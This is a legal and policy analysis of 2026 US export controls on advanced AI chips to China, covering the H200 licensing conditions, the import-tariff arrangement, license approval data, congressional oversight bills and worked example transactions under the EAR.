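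**US supply.** The applicant must show that the exports won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced-node chips, allowing for normal lead times, and won't divert foundry capacity from American customers' chips of a similar or more advanced node. Taken literally, this test is very demanding for Nvidia because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes. A new batch of H200s could therefore displace Blackwell chips that American companies are waiting for. Exports from existing stock are much easier to justify.

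**Quantity.** A company's exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of its shipments of that chip for use in the United States since launch, measured in TPP. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap also rules out chips built only for China, because they have no US shipments.

The chips can't be for a military, military-intelligence or weapons use. No party to the sale can be on the Entity List, and listed parties and military users can't have remote access to the chips.

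The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its customers and protects its data center. The applicant must list intended cloud customers that are located in China, Russia or six other countries, or have a parent company there.

**Models trained on the chips.** If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither this provider nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The provider and its customers also can't give military users or listed parties remote access to those models.

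**Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment. The laboratory must also be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips don't exceed the performance stated in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another.

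The condition on model weights is the most awkward for Chinese buyers. Alibaba, a cloud provider, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained a Qwen model on licensed H200s and published the weights, it would transfer them to people who could not have been named in the license application. BIS would have little reason to accept the argument that "transfer" means only sending weights to a particular recipient, because that reading would let a Chinese military laboratory download them.

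Judging an application depends heavily on information that only the buyer has. Nvidia can count its American sales, but it can't easily find out who uses Alibaba's servers. A laboratory in Texas can establish what a chip does, but its tests can't show who will use the chip. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, although its officials have limited access to data centers in China.

### Why the chips have to enter the United States first

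TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. If Nvidia ships the chips directly from there to China, BIS treats the sale as an export from abroad and applies a presumption of denial. Pillsbury concludes that chips made outside the United States must enter the country before an exporter can send them to China under the new policy.

BIS doesn't explain in detail why it kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. One practical reason is that the testing laboratory has to be in the United States. Shipping through the United States also gives the government a customs record of every batch and a chance to stop it or collect a tariff on it. The presumption of denial for transfers within China similarly makes it difficult for Tencent to resell its H200s to a company that BIS has never reviewed.

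Those reasons don't explain how BIS treats Chinese companies outside China. If Nvidia applied to send H200s from Texas to ByteDance's subsidiary in Tokyo, BIS would presume denial even if the chips had undergone the same laboratory test. BIS made a matching change to § 744.23(d), but it doesn't help the Tokyo subsidiary because it also requires the end user to be in China or Macau. The most likely explanation is that the President had agreed to sales to approved customers in China, and BIS went no further. BIS may also have wanted to stop Chinese companies from building large data centers in countries with plentiful power.

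The result is still hard to defend on security grounds. An application for a data center in Beijing has a better chance of approval than one for a data center in Tokyo, even though American and Japanese officials can inspect the Tokyo site far more easily.

### The 25 percent payment

President Trump said the United States would receive 25 percent of the H200 sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of sales of weaker chips such as the H20. A direct payment in return for an export license raises legal problems because the Constitution prohibits any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a license application.

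The Supreme Court has applied the constitutional ban on export taxes strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it held that the ban covers a tax on insurance for exported goods. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it rejected a harbor charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the port. A payment of 25 percent of the sale price would have the same defect.

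The government used an import tariff instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a tariff increase on semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds as those in the H200 rule. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that foreign-made chips presumably incur the 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. The tariff and the H200 rule both took effect on 15 January 2026. The importer pays $2.5 million on H200s declared at $10 million, but this may be less than 25 percent of what the Chinese buyer pays, because the tariff is based on the value declared at import.

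The tariff is easier to defend than a direct payment, since the Constitution lets the government tax imports and the chips have not yet left the country as exports. But a court that looked at the tariff's effect rather than its form might well call it a tax on exports. The chips come to the United States only because BIS requires it, and they leave as soon as the laboratory has finished. US law also normally lets companies reclaim most of an import duty when they export the goods again, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

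A court may never have to rule on the tariff. The companies that pay it are best placed to challenge it, but they would also be challenging the arrangement that lets them sell to China.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

BIS expected its new policy to bring about 100 more applications a year. By May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26 percent, though some of the rest may still have been pending.

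EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives these figures from the released tables, which are dated 11 May 2026:

| Chinese group | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
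| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These approvals were very large by earlier standards. If all 879,868 chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years. If all 300,000 of the AMD chips in the table were MI325Xs, the 50 percent limit would require AMD to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States before it could export all 300,000.

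Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Being on the list doesn't trigger a license requirement under the EAR, which define military end users separately. But exporters had to confirm that the chips weren't for military end users, and it is awkward for the government to accept that confirmation when the buyer is a company the Defense Department calls military. The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use companies that may have been smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

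The tables mark these transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Some early coverage blamed BIS for the delay. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* gave slow processing as the apparent reason Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China months after the White House agreed. Slow processing may explain the first months, but not why exports stayed low. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Kessler's figure included Hong Kong. The approvals continued, and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE was among the latest buyers.

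By August the main obstacle seems to have been China's own government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case and letting in a limited number of chips, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

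Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She said Nvidia had since stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason.

Sales of $2.4 billion are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, because they would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. The stockpile would also exceed the number of Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, since at least 300,000 of the 879,868 approved chips were AMD's. The estimate of 600,000 may be too high, although BIS approved more buyers later and Nvidia may not have recorded every chip in Hong Kong as a sale.

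Chips stored in Hong Kong are difficult to redirect. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed buyer on the mainland could still receive them if Beijing agreed. But BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications to sell them to another Chinese company or ship them to the same buyer's data center in Singapore. If Beijing continues to refuse, the owner may have to leave the chips in the warehouse or return them to the United States.

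### The response in Congress

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after the President's announcement. The bill would require the government to notify Congress before selling adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales.

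A House bill to control AI chip shipments to China would give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days to review a license (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had included it in its version of the annual defense bill.

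In that version, Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. The President can veto a joint resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he supports. The notice itself might matter more, because members of Congress would learn who the buyers were before the chips shipped, whereas Mast released the names six months after the date on the tables.

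### Is the policy a good idea?

Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, while developers who can't get them help Huawei improve its own chips. The sales also bring Nvidia money for research. According to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), the administration says the chips on sale are generations behind the latest technology. Through legal sales, BIS also learns who wants the chips, which smugglers don't disclose.

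The H200 is old, but a buyer can make up much of the difference between it and the newer B200, which has about 2.3 times its TPP, by using more chips and more electricity. The H200 also has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, for which BIS had imposed a license requirement only eight months before the President's announcement. If Chinese companies received all the chips that BIS approved, they could train far larger models than they can with the few that have arrived.

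Beijing's response partly supports both sides. Beijing is withholding chips that Chinese companies want, evidently because it believes that importing them would slow its domestic industry, as supporters of the sales predicted. But this also means that Washington can't make China dependent on American chips by approving licenses. China can admit a few thousand H200s when its developers need them most and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Mostly because of Beijing's decisions, the United States sells fewer chips than supporters hoped and China gets fewer than opponents feared.

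## How the rules combine in particular transactions

One shipment of AI servers can need a license because of its destination country, the buyer's parent company, and the customers the buyer will serve. The exporter files one application covering all of these requirements, but it has to identify each of them first, because satisfying one usually leaves the others in place.

### Which rule applies when several fit

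License requirements are cumulative. Step 13 of BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (part 732 of the regulations) describes the part 744 requirements as "in addition to" those for listed items and countries. Under § 744.1, if several sections of part 744 fit one buyer, all of them apply. A seller who finds that Japan is not on the country list in part 742 still has to check the buyer and its plans for the item. BIS occasionally avoids overlap, as in the 2023 headquarters requirement, which it wrote to apply only where part 742 did not already require a license.

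Under § 740.1, the license exceptions in part 740 apply to license requirements under General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight. Part 744 requirements arise under General Prohibition Five, so an exporter can use an exception to overcome one only if BIS has extended the exception to that requirement in the regulations.

Such wording exists in a few places. Under Step 13, License Exception TSU also overcomes General Prohibition Five for operating software and updates. A supplier may therefore be able to send an error fix to a buyer that could not receive a new server without a license. The headquarters requirement is another example. In April 2024 BIS added Chinese-headquartered companies to the paragraph of § 740.2 that lists the exceptions still available for advanced chips. The requirement for those companies was then in part 744, so the addition makes sense only if the listed exceptions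 can overcome it.

According to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as of July 2026, high-bandwidth memory can go to countries such as Vietnam without a license only "provided no part 744 or 746 license requirements are applicable".

Section 740.1 lists General Prohibition Eight, on goods in transit, among the prohibitions that license exceptions can overcome, but § 732.4 allows no exceptions to it. Section 740.1 should prevail, because part 732 is an overview and, by its own terms, doesn't alter other provisions of the EAR.

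BIS generally applies every relevant review policy to a license application. Under the advanced-chip policy in § 742.6, however, if an application fits more than one policy, BIS applies "this licensing policy", meaning the one for Macau and the D:5 countries. That policy provides case-by-case review for chips like the H200 and a presumption of denial for everything else, so this rule doesn't subject an eligible H200 application to the presumption of denial.

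It also seems to settle conflicts only within § 742.6. If it also displaced the policies in part 744, BIS would not have needed to make a matching change to § 744.23 in the same rule.

### What guidance can change

BIS prints its "Know Your Customer" guidance in the code, as a supplement to part 732, but says the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". Under Step 18, license requirements depend solely on the item's classification, the destination, the end user, the end use and what US persons do, and a press release can't add or remove any of these factors.

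Guidance still matters because it can give an exporter knowledge, as BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips did, and because BIS can use it to say whether it intends to enforce a requirement. An exporter should therefore record separately whether the regulations require a license and whether BIS has said it will enforce that requirement. BIS's enforcement position can change at any time. Its May 2026 guidance, for example, allowed data centers to keep using certain chips only "until further notice".

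An "is informed" notice creates a binding license requirement. Under § 744.1(b), if BIS gives notice under one of the listed sections while the goods are in transit, the exporter has to stop and get a license. When BIS publishes a new rule, by contrast, it usually lets goods already in transit continue.

### The order of analysis

In part 732, BIS sets out the steps for applying the regulations. The exporter considers the general prohibitions in Steps 7 to 19 before the exceptions in Steps 20 to 24. This order matters because an exporter that starts with the exceptions may find one that fits the chip and the country, and ship without checking the buyer. BIS describes part 736, which contains the ten prohibitions, as "not freestanding", so the exporter also has to follow its references to other parts.

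For advanced chips, the procedure can be reduced to eight steps:

1. Establish whether the item is subject to the EAR. If it is outside the United States, check its origin, its US content and how it was made.
2. Classify the item from the chip's performance and, for a chip below a TPP of 4,800, how its maker designed and marketed it.
3. Identify the final destination, and whether the transaction is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.
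4. Look up the item and destination in § 742.6(a)(6), with any exclusion for the buyer. A blank cell in the Commerce Country Chart is not enough.
5. Go through part 744 and write down every section that applies. Check the headquarters requirement here, whichever section contains it, along with denial orders, the limits on US persons and General Prohibition Ten.
6. Check § 740.2, then look for an exception. Test it separately against each requirement found in steps 4 and 5.
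7. If any requirement remains, find the review policy for each and any sentence that gives one policy precedence. Apply for a license.
8. Read current guidance, keep the records, and start again if the buyer, the use or the location changes.

An exporter in the United States must also enter a license code in its customs filing. An exporter that enters "NLR" ("No License Required") certifies that no license is necessary. The exporter must keep its records for five years.

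The six transactions below take place in December 2026. Unless otherwise noted, no party is on a restricted list or has a military customer.

### H200s sold from Texas to a Chinese cloud company

A Texas dealer wants to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Hangzhou for a data center there. The chips are in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR. They are 3A090.a items and China is in D:5, so § 742.6 requires a license.

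Section 744.24 seems to require a license too. BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located", which on its face includes Hangzhou. The threshold is a TPP of 12 million, and the dealer's chips have a combined TPP of about 158 million. The cloud company will use them for itself and other Chinese companies.

The overlap between § 742.6 and § 744.24 makes little difference for H200s, because BIS reviews applications case by case under both sections. It would matter for B200s, which exceed the H200 rule's limits. BIS would presume denial under § 742.6, and the more favorable policy in § 744.24 would not override that presumption.

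No exception covers the sale, so the dealer needs a license. BIS will review the application case by case if the dealer makes all the required certifications and arranges the laboratory test.

### The same chips shipped from Taiwan

If the dealer instead sends the H200s to Hangzhou from a warehouse in Taiwan, the license requirements are the same as for the Texas shipment, because the chips are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule.

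The review policy in § 742.6 is different. BIS reviews applications for "exports" case by case and presumes denial for "all other applications for exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". The paragraph omits the words "from the United States", which BIS used in the preamble, so the dealer might argue that the first shipment of a new chip out of Taiwan is also an export. That argument is weak because the EAR generally use "export" for shipments out of the United States, and BIS expressly grouped "exports from abroad" with reexports in the preamble.

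The case is harder when the chips pass through both the United States and Taiwan. Suppose a laboratory in Texas tests the H200s, a company in Taiwan builds them into servers, and the servers then go to Hangzhou. If the chips only changed planes in Taiwan, the whole journey would count as an export to China. Building servers is more than transit, so the shipment from Taiwan to Hangzhou looks like a reexport, even though the chips have passed the required test. The dealer can avoid this uncertainty by having the servers built first and then bringing them to the United States for testing.

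For the direct shipment from Taiwan, the answer is clear: the dealer needs a license, and BIS will presume denial.

### Servers for an American company's data center in Malaysia

An American cloud company orders 500 servers, each with eight H100s, from a Texas server maker for the cloud company's own data center in Johor, Malaysia. The servers are 4A090.a items and Malaysia is on the country list, but the exclusion for US-headquartered companies applies. The server maker therefore needs no license under part 742 if it files the required reports.

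The exclusion does not affect part 744. The server maker needs a license, even though the buyer is American, if it knows that the cloud company will rent 95 of the servers to ByteDance. Those 95 servers contain 760 H100s, just enough to exceed the threshold in § 744.24.

It probably needs that license for all 500 servers. Morrison Foerster describes the control as covering items for use in a data center that provides computing power above the threshold to Chinese-headquartered companies. On that wording, the requirement depends on the data center a server is going to, so the other 405 servers would need a license even if only American and Malaysian companies used them.

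An American cloud company therefore has a strong reason to put large Chinese customers in a separate, unlinked data center. Without such customers, the server maker needs no license to ship to Johor. If the server maker knows about the ByteDance contract, it needs a license under § 744.24, and BIS will review the application case by case.

### Servers for a Singaporean operator that later takes a Chinese tenant

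A Singaporean company orders 125 servers, containing a total of 1,000 H100s, for a data center in Singapore. It plans to rent them to local banks and hospitals. The country requirement covers Singapore, the buyer is not a US company, and no exception is available, so the supplier needs a license. The supplier has no reason to expect a Chinese tenant, so § 744.24 does not apply to the delivery.

The review policy for that application is uncertain, though the presumption of denial in § 742.6 doesn't cover a Singaporean-owned buyer in Singapore. The supplier should ask BIS which policy applies before it promises a delivery date.

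Six months later the operator agrees to rent all 1,000 H100s to a model developer headquartered in Hangzhou. The rental is above the threshold, and BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license under § 744.24 before the rental starts.

A rental of only 700 H100s to the developer would fall below the threshold, but it could still violate the license that covered the original delivery. This could happen if the license application described only local banks and hospitals as customers. General Prohibition Nine forbids violating a license.

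It is less clear whether a change of tenant also triggers the country requirement again. Section 742.6 covers transfers within Singapore and has no minimum number of chips. If every change of tenant were a transfer, the operator would need a license to rent one H100 to another local hospital. The 12 million threshold would then have almost no effect in the listed countries, which BIS probably did not intend. The better reading is that a rental becomes a transfer only when it crosses the line in § 744.24, but an operator with many tenants would be wise to ask for an advisory opinion.

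On that reading, the supplier needs a license for the delivery, and the operator later needs a separate one for the rental to the Hangzhou developer. BIS will review the operator's application case by case.

### Gaming cards for a distributor in Vietnam

A distributor in Ho Chi Minh City orders 2,000 RTX 4090 cards from a dealer in Texas for resale to computer shops. Section 742.6 requires a license to export the cards to Vietnam, but § 740.2 does not rule out License Exception ACA, so the dealer can ship them under that exception once it has a written purchase order.

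That answer is right only if nothing in part 744 applies. Suppose the distributor mentions that 300 of the cards are for the Hanoi office of a games company headquartered in Shenzhen. Because the company is headquartered in China, the dealer has to use NAC for those cards and notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping them. It can ship the other 1,700 immediately under ACA.

If one of the final customers were on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR, the cards for that customer would still need a license, because ACA would remove the requirement based on country but not the one based on the listing.

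The distributor has its own obligations because the country requirement covers transfers within Vietnam. It can use ACA for its sales to shops if it has purchase orders. Read literally, the rule also requires a purchase order when a shop sells a single card to a retail customer. BIS is unlikely to pursue such a sale, but that doesn't make the sale legally exempt. The dealer's order as first described doesn't need a license.

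### Server processors for a supercomputer in China

A dealer wants to sell 24,000 ordinary server processors to a weather institute in Nanjing. The processors are in ECCN 3A991, and part 742 does not require a license to send them to China. An exporter that stopped at step 4 would ship them without a license.

The institute has told the dealer that it will put the processors in one machine. Each can do 5 trillion double-precision calculations per second, and together they reach 120 petaflops. They will fill about 250 racks, well within the volume limit in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. The dealer knows what the processors are for, so it needs a license under § 744.23.

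The exceptions in part 740 don't solve the problem. Suppose one processor fails and the dealer wants to replace it under RPL. Part 742 doesn't require a license for the processor, so the dealer doesn't need RPL there. The dealer would have to find an exception in § 744.23 itself.

More sections would apply if the institute also forecast weather for the Chinese navy. Section 744.17 restricts sales of microprocessors to military users, and § 744.21 covers many 3A991 items for military users in China. The dealer would still submit one application, but BIS would review it under the policies of all three sections.

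For the civilian institute, the dealer needs a license and can expect a presumption of denial because the buyer is Chinese. It can ask for case-by-case review if a foreign-made processor that does the same job is available and does not need a license under § 744.23. This argument is realistic because China makes its own server processors, but the dealer would have to show that one of them does the same job.

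### How two of the answers changed after 2024

BIS's October 2023 rule was still the main law on advanced chips at the end of 2024. The sale to Hangzhou and the Singaporean operator's business would have had very different results under that rule.

| Transaction | December 2024 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s from Texas to the Hangzhou cloud company | License; presumption of denial | License; case by case | License; case by case |
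| Delivery of 1,000 H100s to the Singaporean operator | No license | License or exception under the code, but BIS was not enforcing this | License |
| Rental of those H100s to the Hangzhou developer | Generally no license | Generally no license | License; case by case |

In December 2024 a Chinese developer had little chance of getting H200s delivered to Hangzhou, but could rent any number of them in Singapore. Since then, selling the chips to China has become easier and renting them out in Singapore has become harder.

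Exporters should distinguish between what the regulations require and what BIS enforces. In the June 2026 delivery to Singapore, a supplier that shipped without a license, relying on BIS's non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, faced little risk of action by BIS but had not complied with the regulations as codified.

The supplier could have complied fairly easily. The order was below the annual limit in LPP, the small-quantity exception that was still in part 740 at the time. If the operator had not used up its allowance, the supplier could have notified BIS and shipped under LPP. But BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, so few exporters had reason to use an exception to it.

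BIS has since removed both the requirement and the exception, but that does not make an earlier unlicensed shipment lawful. A bank that now wants to lend against the servers should ask whether the supplier used License Exception LPP. If it did not, the bank is relying on BIS continuing not to take enforcement action over such shipments.
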